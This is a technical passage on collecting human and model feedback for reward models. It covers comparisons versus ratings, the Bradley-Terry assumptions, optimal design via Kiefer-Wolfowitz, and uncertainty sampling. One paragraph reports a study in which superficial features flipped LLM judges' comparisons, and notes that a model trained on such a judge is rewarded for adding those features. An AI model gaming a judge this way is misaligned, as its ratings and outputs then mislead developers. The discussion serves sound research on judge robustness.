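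| Task | Error in comparisons | Error in converted scores | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Age of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distance between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
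| Quality of advertising taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |

Direct comparisons had fewer errors in six of the seven tasks, so workers were evidently not just scoring each item privately and subtracting the scores. The advantage was large for circles and piano notes and small for most of the others. Taglines and search results are closest to what preference models learn from, but they have no correct answers, so error there means how often workers disagreed with one another. The 2014 version reported a 46 per cent error for converted distances, against 20 per cent in the revision, so any single row deserves little weight.

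The times also make comparisons look quicker than they were, because they cover a whole task and the comparison version presented the same questions in pairs. If each question appeared in only one pair, a worker gave half as many answers, so each comparison took between 0.9 and 1.5 times as long as a score.

A comparison supplies at most one bit of information, while a score from 0 to 100 can take 101 values. One might therefore expect scores to pull ahead as the data grow. Shah and colleagues proved that they do not. Suppose a developer has m items and n labels, and spreads the labels evenly over all items or all pairs. Scores with noise variance σ_c² have an average squared error per item of

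σ_c²·m/n

This is the minimax error, meaning the lowest error that any method can guarantee whatever the true rewards are. For comparisons under Thurstone's model, with noise variance σ_o² and rewards between −B and B, the minimax error lies between

0.0008·κ·σ_o²·m/n and (5/κ²)·σ_o²·m/n

where κ = Φ(2B/σ_o)·(1 − Φ(2B/σ_o)) and Φ is the cumulative normal curve. Both kinds of label have the factor m/n, so doubling the labels halves the error in either case. Once n is large enough for the bounds to apply, the choice depends on the noise and the range of rewards, and a developer does not have to revisit it as the project grows.

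Under the theorem, comparisons are better if σ_c² exceeds (5/κ²)σ_o², and scores are better if σ_c² is below 0.0008·κ·σ_o². With B = 1 and σ_o = 1, comparisons are certain to be better only if the noise in a score has a standard deviation above 100, and scores are certain to be better only if it is below 0.004. Any realistic case falls between these two values. Shah and colleagues leave tighter constants to future work and suggest a pilot to measure the noise, using a few labels of each kind on items with known answers.

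The result also depends on which pairs the raters compare. If they compare items only in a chain, first with second, second with third and so on, errors accumulate along the chain, and the worst-case error per item grows at least as fast as m²/n. Ratings don't require a choice of pairs, because each one refers directly to the scale.

Shah and colleagues fitted models to the answers of five randomly chosen workers. Comparisons gave a lower squared error than scores for distances (0.168 against 0.330) and piano notes (0.444 against 0.508), while scores gave a slightly lower error for spelling (0.350 against 0.358). Comparisons gave a better ranking in all three.

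More recent experiments with experts also favour comparisons for ranking. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 15 experts judge 150 Chinese paintings in three categories, with five experts per category. The experts scored every painting in their category from 1 to 5 on five qualities and compared about half the possible pairs. They agreed more on rankings from comparisons than on rankings from scores, with a Kendall's W of 0.795 against 0.697 (1 is perfect agreement). There were 12 times as many comparisons as scores, but the advantage remained when Zhao and colleagues equalised the numbers.

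A larger difference appears in *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), in which practising lawyers judged answers to 30 legal tasks, written by prompting for three levels of quality. The average rank correlation with the intended order was 0.908 for comparisons and 0.150 for scores. Comparisons also took less than half as long as scoring. However, the scores were totals of points for predefined criteria rather than overall ratings, and such criteria can miss whatever the prompts changed. The gap is also much smaller for individual judgments, where the better answer won 66.9 per cent of direct comparisons and 54.2 per cent of those inferred from scores.

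For simpler items, the time saving can disappear. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people judged how well captions described images. Comparing was not significantly faster than rating, because reading the captions took up much of the roughly ten seconds per judgment. However, raters agreed more when they compared.

### Language models as raters

Results are less consistent when a language model supplies the labels. *PersEvalBench* (2026) had five models judge 403 pairs of answers, each with one answer that used information about the user appropriately. The models chose the right answer in 89.0 per cent of direct comparisons. When they scored each answer from 1 to 5, the right one received the higher score in only 63.0 per cent of pairs. Another 35.9 per cent were ties, so the scores reversed the order in only about 1 per cent. The weakness was the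 coarse scale, and breaking the ties at random would raise accuracy to 81 per cent.

A finer score can remove most ties. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) used average grades instead of whole ones, as in the ordinal reward model described earlier, and found that scoring texts one at a time tended to work better than comparing them and took less computation. Comparisons did help after fine-tuning. *MENLO* (2025), which tests how native-like answers sound in 47 languages, found instead that prompted models did better with comparisons. Showing them two answers together improved their accuracy in predicting preferences by up to 18.0 per cent over single scoring.

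Comparisons can also make a judge easier to mislead. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) added features that judges favour but that do not improve an answer. This flipped about 35 per cent of comparisons and 9 per cent of judgments based on absolute scores. Part of the difference may come from coarse scores, which often stay the same when an answer changes slightly. The difference still matters for training, because a language model that learns from an easily misled judge is rewarded for adding the same features.

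### Trade-offs between prompts

All these experiments measure how well labels recover an order. Training a language model also requires trade-offs, since a change that improves some answers often makes others worse. Whitfill and Slocum prove that comparisons between answers to the same prompt cannot determine whether such a trade-off is worthwhile.

The proof needs only two prompts. Suppose model 1 gives the better answer to a medical question and model 2 gives the better answer to a request for a poem. One developer values the medical improvement at 10 and the poetic one at 1, while another values them at 1 and 10. Both developers give the same two comparisons, one win for each model, so any algorithm that receives only comparisons must choose the same model for both, and that choice is wrong for one of them. More comparisons do not help, because the two developers agree about every pair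 of answers to the same prompt.

To supply the missing information, Whitfill and Slocum asked for money values. Five labellers saw pairs of answers and stated how much they would pay to replace the worse with the better. If w is the stated amount, the reward model minimises

Σ (r(better) − r(worse) − w)²

With enough data and no errors in w, this recovers the right trade-offs if value is proportional to money. The dataset has more than 25,000 judgments. In one example, a labeller valued replacing an answer that consisted only of "#NAME?" at 6.34. In another, the value given for replacing a correct but chatty explanation with a more formal one was 0.13. The labellers reported informally that stating an amount took 6 to 10 per cent longer than choosing alone.

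These labels rate the difference between two answers, so they do not show that absolute ratings of single answers would work as well. Subtracting two absolute ratings gives the same kind of information only if the steps of the scale are equal and mean the same for every prompt. Whitfill and Slocum doubt that ordinary five-point scales meet these conditions. Their labels also leave the additive constants undetermined, as comparisons do.

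On held-out pairs, a model trained on the amounts predicted them with 56 per cent lower squared error than one trained on choices. This shows that the amounts contain a learnable signal, but the test favours the first model because only that model was trained on the money scale. In a more direct test, labellers said which of two language models they preferred overall, when the two differed on just three prompts. Training on amounts put more weight on the preferred model in 90.3 per cent of 401 cases, compared with 83.3 per cent for training on choices. So the impossibility result describes a worst case, and choices alone were usually enough in this small setting.

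In full training runs, the two methods favoured the preferred response about equally often (51.6 and 51.1 per cent). When Whitfill and Slocum weighted the responses by the stated amounts, the figures were 56.7 and 52.8 per cent. The model trained on amounts did worse on purely stylistic differences (55.6 against 66.7 per cent), as one would expect if it traded small improvements for larger ones.

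### Whether choice frequencies measure strength

The proof treats every comparison as certain, but real raters are inconsistent, and under the Bradley-Terry model their inconsistency reveals the size of the reward gap between two answers. If 60 per cent of raters prefer one answer to the other in one pair, and 95 per cent do in a second pair, the gaps are about 0.4 and 3. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) confirms that if the same set of rewards generates all the comparisons, many comparisons of each pair recover those rewards up to a constant, which is enough to identify the best option.

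Against the reply, Whitfill and Slocum point out that real datasets rarely contain many comparisons of the same pair. This matters less than it seems to, because a preference model pools different pairs with similar features, as any logistic regression does. Their objection about what choice frequencies mean is harder to answer. Frequencies measure how reliably people notice a difference and agree about its direction, which need not match its importance. For example, almost everyone will prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake, and about as many will prefer safe medical advice to dangerous advice, although the second difference matters far more.

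Mixed groups of users cause a second problem, which *Distortion of AI Alignment* analyses. Suppose three quarters of users prefer A to B with a gap of 1, and the other quarter prefer B with a gap of 4. The average gap is 0.25 in favour of B. But users choose A 55 per cent of the time, so fitting a single Bradley-Terry model gives a gap of 0.2 in favour of A. If users could rate both items on a shared scale, the average ratings would correctly favour B.

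If the reply is right, people should repeat strong preferences more consistently than weak ones. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged 75 pairs again after three days. They favoured the same response in 34 of the 46 pairs (73.9 per cent) where they had first called one response "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (58.6 per cent) where they had called one "slightly better". Under the Bradley-Terry model, these rates correspond to score gaps of about 1.7 and 0.9. The difference fits the reply, but with so few pairs it could easily be chance.

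Whitfill and Slocum found that the stated amounts cluster more tightly around the centre than they would under a logistic distribution, which they take as evidence against Bradley-Terry. This is weak evidence, because the model assumes logistic noise for each pair, and the spread of amounts over many pairs also depends on which pairs are in the dataset.

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) gives an exact condition for the Bradley-Terry model to hold. The condition implies that odds multiply. If raters prefer A to B by 2 to 1 and B to C by 3 to 1, they must prefer A to C by 6 to 1. When the condition fails, training finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the real probabilities, giving more weight to pairs that appear often.

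The Bradley-Terry model can fit pairwise choices perfectly even if its rewards don't measure importance. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the model holds exactly when a developer builds each pair by independently drawing one answer from a good source and one from a bad source, and labels the first as better. An answer's reward is then the natural log of how many times as likely the good source is to produce it as the bad one. An answer 20 times as likely to come from the good source has a reward of about 3, whether the bad source makes spelling mistakes or recommends the wrong dose of a drug. Developers can therefore use choice frequencies to estimate the strength of a preference only if they have a separate reason to think that people choose less consistently when less is at stake.

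### Asking how much better

A developer can avoid relying on frequencies by asking raters how strongly they prefer one option to the other. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) uses a slider to do this for robots. The user watches two robot movements and moves the slider towards the better one, up to 1 in either direction. The slider's position represents the difference in reward between the two movements, divided by the smallest difference at which the user would push the slider all the way.

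In a linear model without noise, a choice between two movements shows only which side of a plane the weights θ lie on. A slider position short of the limit also shows how much the user prefers one movement, relative to the user's scale, which narrows the possible weights much further. In a simulated driving task with ten features, 20 random slider questions gave a cosine similarity of 0.75 between the learned and true weights, compared with 0.64 for choice questions that included an "about equal" option. The simulation assumed slider noise of 0.1, but after pilot trials with people, Wilde and colleagues used 0.35 in their two user studies, which had 18 and 14 participants.

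After ten questions, the models trained on slider answers predicted people's later slider answers significantly better than the models trained on plain choices. People did not significantly prefer the movements the robot learned from slider answers, and they found plain choices easier. The slider's extra information improved the estimated reward, but the task may have been too simple for this to change the robot's best movement.

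HelpSteer2-Preference (Wang et al., 2024) was an early head-to-head test of absolute ratings and comparisons for language models. Annotators scored each of two responses, then said which was better and whether it was slightly, clearly or much better. The difference between the two scores correlated at 0.90 with the stated preference, so the separate scores contained most of the same information. However, people who have just given two scores may try to state a preference consistent with them, which would raise the correlation.

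| Training on the same responses | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Comparisons, direction only | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Absolute helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Ratings first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |

The weighted version multiplies the Bradley-Terry loss by 1, 2 or 3 according to the stated strength of the preference. With this weighting, comparisons and ratings scored 0.3 points apart, which is too small a difference to separate them on a test of 2,985 tasks. Extrapolating from the ratings model to the combined one raised the score to 94.1. RewardBench consists of pairs, so it doesn't measure whether a model's scale is meaningful, which is the main thing ratings add. *Beyond Binary Preferences* later replaced the fixed weights with learned thresholds and reported that this consistently improved results across benchmarks.

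Zhao and colleagues' 2026 study of paintings tested the combination again, both for human labels and for training. They converted the experts' comparisons into scores by two methods, which gave nearly identical results when both were anchored to paintings whose ratings the experts agreed on. Without these anchors, the average error on the five-point scale rose from 0.157 to 0.282. They then trained an image model on its own judgments of unlabelled paintings and measured its rank correlation with the experts' combined scores. The correlation was 0.504 before training and 0.557 after training on the model's single scores. Training on majority votes from its comparisons raised it to 0.628, but the resulting model put nearly all paintings in a narrow band of high scores. The best result, 0.709, came from comparing each painting with ten reference paintings and converting the outcomes to a scale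 from 1 to 5.

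## Choosing all the questions in advance: optimal design

A developer who fits a linear preference model by least squares can choose all the items before collecting any ratings, because the precision of the fit depends only on the rated items' features. Optimal design is the branch of statistics concerned with how best to make this choice.

### The variance of a prediction

Suppose raters have given n scores with independent noise of variance 1. The least-squares estimate of the weights is

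θ̂ = (Σ x xᵀ)⁻¹ Σ x y

Both sums run over the rated items, and x xᵀ is the d × d table of products of x's features. Replacing y with x·θ + η gives the error of the estimate:

θ̂ − θ = (Σ x xᵀ)⁻¹ Σ x η

The predicted reward of an item a is therefore off by a·(θ̂ − θ), a weighted sum of the n noise terms in which each rating has the weight a·(Σ x xᵀ)⁻¹x. For independent noise of variance 1, the variance of this sum is the sum of the squared weights, which simplifies to a·(Σ x xᵀ)⁻¹a. Dividing Σ x xᵀ by n gives the design matrix V, the average of x xᵀ over the ratings, so

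variance of the prediction for a = a·V⁻¹a / n

The prediction variance depends on the budget n and the item's variance factor a·V⁻¹a, but not on the scores y. The variance factor depends only on the share of the ratings that each item receives. If the noise has variance s² instead of 1, every prediction variance is multiplied by s² and the best plan stays the same.

In the earlier example, answers give only a conclusion, (1, 0), only the reasons, (0, 1), or both, (1, 1). If each kind of answer receives a third of the ratings, V has 2/3 on its diagonal and 1/3 elsewhere, and all three variance factors are 2. With 300 ratings, each prediction has a variance of 2/300, or a typical error of 0.08 points. If the developer has only the two partial answers rated, 150 times each, their factors are still 2, but the complete answer has a factor of 4 because its predicted reward is the sum of both weights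 and includes the errors in both.

### Four criteria

One design can be better for some items and worse for others, so the developer has to decide what to optimise.

| Criterion | What the design optimises | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| D-optimal | The determinant of V, as large as possible | Precise estimates of all weights jointly |
| G-optimal | The largest variance factor in the pool, as small as possible | No item badly misjudged |
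| A-optimal | The trace of V⁻¹ (the sum of its diagonal), as small as possible | Precise individual weights on average |
| V-optimal | The average variance factor over a chosen set of items, as small as possible | Accurate predictions on average |

The determinant measures how tightly the ratings confine θ. The plausible values of θ form an ellipsoid around the estimate, whose volume is proportional to 1/√(det V). In the example, det V is 1/3 with three equal shares and 1/4 when only the partial answers are rated, so equal shares make the ellipsoid's volume about 13 per cent smaller. According to Stanford's slides, this criterion favours diverse items because further ratings in a direction already well covered increase the determinant less and less.

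G-optimality suits a filter with a fixed threshold, where one badly misjudged item can slip through. A-optimality suits a developer who wants to interpret the weights, for example to learn how much a passenger cares about a car's speed. The A-optimal design depends on the units of the features, because measuring speed in metres per second instead of kilometres per hour changes the size of the weight and its error. The other three criteria do not depend on units. V-optimality (the name is unrelated to the matrix V) suits a developer who knows which items the model will have to score and cares about the average error.

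### The Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem

The D- and G-criteria look like different goals, but they lead to the same designs. Kiefer and Wolfowitz (1960), in *The Equivalence of Two Extremum Problems*, proved that three statements about a design are equivalent, provided that the pool covers all d directions of feature space:

1. The design maximises det V.
2. The design minimises the largest variance factor.
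3. The largest variance factor equals d, the number of features.

The proof starts with the average of the items' variance factors, weighted by each item's share of the ratings. For any design, this average is exactly d, because it equals the trace of V⁻¹V, which is the d × d identity matrix. The largest factor is at least the average, so no design can bring it below d.

The next step is to ask what happens to the determinant when the developer moves a small share ε of the ratings to an item x, taking it from all items in proportion. The logarithm of det V changes by about

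ε(x·V⁻¹x − d)

If any item has a factor above d, the shift increases the determinant, so the design was not D-optimal. Every factor under a D-optimal design is therefore at most d, which makes the design G-optimal too. The converse holds because log det V is a concave function of the design, so a design that no small shift can improve is D-optimal.

Developers can use the third statement to check whether a plan is optimal. A plan with equal shares for the three kinds of answer has factors of 2, 2 and 2, and d = 2, so no other plan can have a larger determinant or a smaller worst-case variance. The plan without the complete answer fails this test, and the factor of 4 for the complete answer shows that this answer needs more ratings.

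Every item with a positive share has a factor of exactly d, because these factors average d and none exceeds it. Several designs may be optimal, but Kiefer and Wolfowitz showed that they all have the same matrix V, so the choice among them doesn't affect how well any item is predicted. The points with x·V⁻¹x ≤ d form the smallest ellipsoid centred on zero that contains the whole pool. The rated items lie on its surface, so an optimal design consists of items with extreme features.

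### Designs for whole lists

Mukherjee and colleagues extended the theorem to queries in which a rater scores all K answers to a prompt. They represent prompt i by a matrix Aᵢ whose K columns are the feature vectors of its answers. If π(i) is the share of queries that go to prompt i, the design matrix is

V = Σ π(i) AᵢAᵢᵀ

where AᵢAᵢᵀ is the sum of x xᵀ over the K answers. The variance factor of a list is the trace of AᵢᵀV⁻¹Aᵢ, which is the sum of the factors of its answers. Dividing it by the number of queries gives the total variance of the K predictions.

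With these definitions, the three statements remain equivalent, by the same proof. The smallest possible worst-case factor is still d for lists of any length. Longer lists help because the same total d covers more answers.

Aᵢ keeps the answers separate because averaging their features can hide how informative a prompt is. If a prompt has two answers with the features (1, 0) and (−1, 0), rating both measures the first weight twice, but their average is (0, 0), which would make the prompt look worthless. The grouping also changes which prompts are worth asking about. In an illustration with four prompts and two answers to each, Mukherjee and colleagues found that a traditional design selected prompts 1, 3 and 4, while the list design selected 2, 3 and 4.

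An optimal design never needs more than d(d+1)/2 lists, however large the pool is. A symmetric d × d matrix has d(d+1)/2 entries that can vary freely. If more lists than that have positive shares, their matrices AᵢAᵢᵀ are linearly dependent, so the developer can raise some shares and lower others without changing V. Continuing until one share reaches zero removes a list, and the developer can repeat this until at most d(d+1)/2 lists remain. Six lists are enough for three features, but the limit for 100 features is 5,050, which may be more than the whole pool.

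Mukherjee and colleagues call their method Dope, for D-optimal preference elicitation. For absolute ratings, it works as follows:

1. For each prompt i, put the feature vectors of its K answers into the matrix Aᵢ.
2. Write the design matrix V as a function of the shares π(i).
3. Find the shares π* that maximise log det V.
4. For each of n rounds, draw a prompt at random, with probability π*(i) for prompt i.
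5. Collect a rating for each of the K answers to that prompt.
6. After the last round, estimate θ by least squares from all nK ratings.
7. For every prompt in the pool, including those that no rater saw, sort the answers by x·θ̂ and return the order.

The ratings are used only in steps 5 and 6, so the developer can send out all n queries at once, to as many raters as are available. However, the developer cannot change the plan if the early scores are surprising.

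### One rare feature among 100 prompts

In Mukherjee and colleagues' example from the introduction, the two answers to each of L prompts have the features (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), except that the last prompt has (0, 1, 0) instead of (1, 0, 0). If the last prompt receives a share p of the queries, V is a diagonal matrix with the entries 1 − p, p and 1, and its inverse has the entries 1/(1 − p), 1/p and 1. The variance factors are therefore

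1/(1 − p) + 1 for an ordinary prompt
1/p + 1 for the last prompt

Uniform sampling means p = 1/L, so the last prompt's factor is L + 1, or 101 for 100 prompts. The determinant, p(1 − p), is largest at p = 1/2, where both factors equal 3, the number of features. Half the queries then go to the last prompt. The other half can all go to one ordinary prompt or be spread over all 99, since V is the same either way. Uniform sampling needs about 34 times as many queries as this design to guarantee the same worst-case variance.

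The picture changes if the developer cares about the average.

| Design for 100 prompts | Share of the last prompt | Factor of an ordinary prompt | Factor of the last prompt | Average factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1% | 2.01 | 101 | 3.00 |
| D-, G- and A-optimal | 50% | 3 | 3 | 3.00 |
| V-optimal over the pool | 9% | 2.10 | 11.95 | 2.20 |

On average, the G-optimal design is no better than uniform sampling. The V-optimal design gives the last prompt nine times its share under uniform sampling. This lowers the average but leaves that prompt with a factor of about 12.

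The tie in the last column is partly a coincidence of this pool. Under uniform sampling, the average factor over the pool is always d, by the first step of the Kiefer-Wolfowitz proof. Under a G-optimal design, no list has a factor above d, so the average is at most d and can be lower. If the design's shares translate into exact numbers of queries, the design therefore improves the worst case without increasing the average variance. How much it lowers the average depends on how many lists have factors below d.

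Rating whole lists also has a drawback, because it can spread the ratings unevenly. In this pool, 100 queries under the optimal list design give 50 ratings for each of the first two directions and 100 for the third, so the variances of the three weights are 0.02, 0.02 and 0.01. If the developer could collect 200 ratings of single answers instead, an equal split would bring all three variances to 0.015. Lists are still the better choice if reading the prompt takes most of the rater's time.

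### Computing the design

General-purpose software can find the best shares because log det V is concave and the constraints are linear. Mukherjee and colleagues used one such package, CVXPY, which took about 5 seconds for 100 lists and 50 seconds for 800.

For larger pools, developers can use the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which improves a design one list at a time. Each step has three parts:

1. Compute the variance factor of every list under the current design.
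2. Pick the list with the largest factor.
3. Move a share α of the weight to that list and shrink all other shares by the factor 1 − α, choosing α so that det V is as large as possible.

For single items, the best α is (g − d)/(d(g − 1)), where g is the largest factor. In the example with three kinds of answer, d = 2, and starting with half the weight on each partial answer gives g = 4, so α = 1/3. One step moves a third of the weight to the complete answer, which gives the optimal design. Larger problems take many steps. The developer can stop when g is close to d, because log det V is at most g − d below its maximum.

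The algorithm has the same structure as Fedorov's method for D-optimal design, to which Atwood added steps in 1973 that take weight away from items chosen too early. Researchers observed that Atwood's version was fast long before anyone could fully explain why. *An Away-Step Frank-Wolfe Method for Minimizing Logarithmically-Homogeneous Barriers* (2023) proved that its error shrinks geometrically from any starting point. *Analysis of the Frank-Wolfe Method for Convex Composite Optimization* (2020) proved that, for the basic version, the number of steps needed to come within ε of the maximum grows in proportion to 1/ε. The standard proof does not apply here because it assumes a limit on how quickly the slope of the objective can change, and the variance factors have no such limit when some direction has almost no ratings.

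Frank-Wolfe also keeps designs small, as Thekumparampil, Hiranandani and colleagues (2024) point out in *Comparing Few to Rank Many*. Each step adds at most one new list, so a design that starts with a few lists gains at most 100 more in 100 steps.

Thekumparampil and colleagues had a harder problem because they let the developer assemble the lists. Choosing 10 of 100 answers for a rater to rank gives about 17 trillion possible sets, too many to check even once. Their algorithm, DopeWolfe, draws a random sample of sets at each step, here 100,000, and picks the best of those. The proven limit on the number of steps rises with the ratio of all sets to sampled sets, here about 170 million, so it is useless for predicting running time. In practice, they saw no such slowdown. On a smaller problem with 161,700 sets, 1,000 steps took 27 minutes on a large server, and about 100 steps were usually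 enough.

Absolute ratings avoid this difficulty because the factor of a set is the sum of the factors of its items. The best set of ten at any step is therefore the ten items with the largest factors. A ranking provides information about pairs, so the best set depends on how the items differ from one another.

### From shares to whole queries

An optimal design may assign 2.4 of ten queries to a prompt, which the developer must round to a whole number. Mukherjee and colleagues and course notes from the University of Washington suggest rounding every positive number up. This adds less than one query for each prompt used, so the total exceeds the budget by at most d(d+1)/2. Kiefer and Wolfowitz had already noted that rounding reduces efficiency only slightly when the budget n is large, since the relative loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

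With a small budget, the extra queries can be a serious problem. The limit is six for three features but 666 for 36 features, which may be more than the developer planned to buy. The developer can reduce the number of extra queries by looking for an optimal or nearly optimal design that uses fewer lists. With fewer than d ratings, any plan needs ridge regularisation or fewer features.

Dope avoids rounding by drawing prompts at random according to their shares. The total number of queries matches the budget exactly, but the number each prompt receives can differ from the plan. With ten queries in the 100-prompt example, the last prompt should receive five. There is a 5.5 per cent chance that it receives two or fewer, which raises the variance of the second weight from 0.2 to at least 0.5. Mukherjee and colleagues' bounds on the prediction error and the ranking loss assume exact counts, so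 for small budgets it is safer to fix the counts in advance where possible.

### What the plan takes for granted

An optimal design is optimal for a particular set of features, but a language model's features often change while the reward model trains, and the design may then cover the new ones poorly. Mukherjee and colleagues kept the features fixed in their experiments and compressed them heavily, to 36 or 100 numbers per answer, which makes planning practical but loses some information.

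The design also relies on the reward being a weighted sum, and it collects little evidence that could show otherwise. Suppose each answer has two features, a constant 1 and a length between 0 and 1. The optimal design puts half of the ratings at length 0 and half at length 1. If the true reward is 2 at both ends and 4 in the middle, the fitted model predicts 2 everywhere, which is two points too low in the middle. No number of ratings under the same plan would reveal the error. Rating some items inside the range would reduce precision slightly but make the error detectable.

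A smaller departure from linearity does limited damage. In *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019) considered the case where a linear model with d features is off by at most ε on every item. They used the Kiefer-Wolfowitz theorem to prove that checking a few well-chosen items is enough to find one whose reward is within a constant multiple of ε√d of the best. With 100 features and ε = 0.1 points, that is on the order of one point. Guaranteeing an error on the order of ε itself can require checking almost every item.

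Another assumption is that all ratings are equally noisy, but raters may disagree much more about poems than about arithmetic. If the standard deviation s of each item's noise is known, the developer can divide the item's feature vector by s before computing V. But the D- and G-criteria may then lead to different plans. In the 100-prompt example, suppose the rare answer has noise with a standard deviation of 2, and all other answers still have 1. The determinant is still largest with half of the queries on the last prompt, which leaves a factor of 9 for that prompt and 3 for the others. To minimise the worst case, the developer has to raise the last prompt's share to 80 per cent, where both factors are 6. The theorem still holds for the rescaled vectors, but it then equalises each prediction's variance relative to the item's own noise.

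The worst-case objective makes the design sensitive to outliers. In the example, the rare answer gets half of the budget even if it is worthless. A developer can remove such items first, or use a V-optimal design over items that represent future use. Mukherjee and colleagues mention average error as a possible alternative but leave it for later work.

They also acknowledge that their design may not be the best for ranking. The order of two answers depends on the difference between their predicted rewards, and errors that affect both equally cancel. The University of Washington notes make the same point about finding the best item. The ratings should reduce the variance of (x − x*)·θ̂, where x* is the best item, but a G-optimal design reduces the variance of x·θ̂. Since x* is unknown at the start, the notes propose a design that covers the differences between all items that could still be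 the best.

### Designs for comparisons

If raters compare items instead of scoring them, the developer uses feature differences in place of features. For a pair of answers, the developer computes z = x_A − x_B and builds V from z zᵀ. For a ranking of K answers, the matrix Aᵢ has one difference per column, for each of the K(K−1)/2 pairs. The equivalence theorem still applies to these matrices. The version of Dope for rankings uses the same optimisation, then fits θ by maximum likelihood instead of least squares.

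This can make the same prompt valuable for ratings but nearly useless for comparisons. Two nearly identical answers with unusual features are worth rating because they provide two measurements of a poorly known direction. Comparing them provides almost no information about θ because their features are almost the same.

In the 100-prompt example, the differences are (1, 0, −1) for ordinary prompts and (0, 1, −1) for the last one. They span only two directions, because adding the same number to all three weights changes no comparison. Mukherjee and colleagues remove this ambiguity by requiring the weights to sum to zero. Within the two remaining directions, the best design again assigns half the queries to the last prompt, which reduces the worst-case factor from 100 under uniform sampling to 2.

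Comparisons add one complication that ratings under least squares do not have. According to Stanford's slides, the Fisher information from a pair, which measures how much its answer is expected to narrow down θ, is

p(1 − p) z zᵀ

where p is the probability that the rater prefers A. This probability depends on the unknown weights, so the developer cannot compute the exact design in advance. Mukherjee and colleagues assume that θ and all feature vectors have length at most 1. Reward gaps then stay within 2, and p(1 − p) lies between 0.105 and 0.25. They replace the varying factor with a constant lower bound, which weakens their guarantees by a constant but lets them plan every query beforehand. With larger gaps, the approximation becomes poor. For answers A and D about ice, whose rewards differ by 3.4, p(1 − p) is only 0.03. A design that ignores this factor overrates such pairs, because answers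 with very different features often have very different rewards too.

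## Asking where the model is least certain

An optimal design settles every query before the first rating arrives. A developer can instead choose one query at a time, always requesting a rating for the item whose predicted reward is least certain. This rule is uncertainty sampling, which *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces to work by Lewis and Gale in 1994. For ratings, it has four steps:

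1. Fit the preference model to the ratings collected so far.
2. Compute the variance of the predicted reward for every unrated item.
3. Request a rating for the item with the largest variance.
4. Add the rating to the data and return to step 1.

### The linear case

In a linear model, let M be the sum of x xᵀ over all ratings so far, plus λ on the diagonal for ridge regularisation. Apart from λ, M is the design matrix V times the number of ratings. If the noise has variance 1, the variance of an item's predicted reward is x·M⁻¹x. Rating the item changes M to M + x xᵀ, and the matrix determinant lemma gives the effect on the determinant:

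log det(M + x xᵀ) − log det M = log(1 + x·M⁻¹x)

This is because M + x xᵀ factors as M^½(I + u uᵀ)M^½, where u = M^(−½)x. The matrix I + u uᵀ stretches vectors along u by a factor of 1 + u·u and leaves vectors perpendicular to u unchanged. Its determinant is therefore 1 + u·u, which equals 1 + x·M⁻¹x.

The right-hand side grows with the variance, so rating the item with the largest variance increases the determinant most. Uncertainty sampling is therefore greedy D-optimal design, one rating at a time. *Active Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Kveton, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the same identity to choose pairs of answers. Uncertainty sampling is also a version of the Frank-Wolfe algorithm with step sizes set in advance, because after n ratings, the next one moves 1/(n + 1) of the weight to the item with the largest variance factor.

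In the earlier example, the three kinds of answer are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). With λ = 1, their variances before any ratings are 1, 1 and 2, so the first query goes to the complete answer, (1, 1). All three variances then fall to 2/3. If ties go to the kind with the fewest ratings, the next two queries go to the partial answers. The complete answer then has the largest variance again, at 0.5 against 0.375 for the others. Each round of three queries covers every kind once, which reproduces the equal shares of the optimal design.

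This calculation doesn't use the scores y, so in a linear model with known noise, the developer could work out the whole sequence of queries before collecting any ratings. The same is true if the noise level is unknown, as long as all items share it and λ stays fixed.

The step-by-step version is still convenient because it needs no rounding and the developer can stop whenever the money runs out. It also takes little computation, since the Sherman-Morrison formula updates M⁻¹ in about d² operations instead of inverting the matrix again. By the same formula, a rating reduces the variance v of the rated item to v/(1 + v) and never increases the variance of another item. For large pools, Kveton and colleagues save more time by comparing only 256 randomly drawn candidates at each step.

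### A Gaussian-process reward model

Ratings can influence the next query if the model uses them to learn how similar items are, or if the selection rule also takes the predicted reward into account. *Active Reward Learning* (Daniel, Viering and colleagues, 2014) introduced a method for robots in which both happen. An expert watches selected movements and rates each with a number. A model fitted to these ratings then predicts rewards for all the other movements, and the robot learns from those predictions.

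The researchers preferred numerical ratings to comparisons because a comparison supplies at most one bit, while a review by the psychologist George Miller had put the capacity of human judgment at 1.6 to 3.9 bits for stimuli that vary in one dimension.

Their reward model is a Gaussian process, which predicts that movements with similar features have similar rewards. The similarity of two feature vectors is

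k(x, x′) = a² exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²)

where a sets how much rewards vary and ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. Let K be the table of similarities between all rated movements, with the noise variance s² added on its diagonal, and let k be the list of similarities between a new movement and the rated ones. The predicted reward then has

mean μ = k·K⁻¹y
variance σ² = a² − k·K⁻¹k

Suppose a and ℓ are 1, s² is 0.25, and the expert has given one movement a score of 2. For a new movement at distance 1, the similarity is 0.61, so the predicted reward is 0.61 × 2/1.25 = 0.97, with a variance of 0.71. At distance 3, the prediction is 0.02 and the variance is almost 1, its value before any ratings. When a, ℓ and s are fixed, the scores y again affect only the mean. But the algorithm refits these parameters to the scores, which can change which movement has the largest variance.

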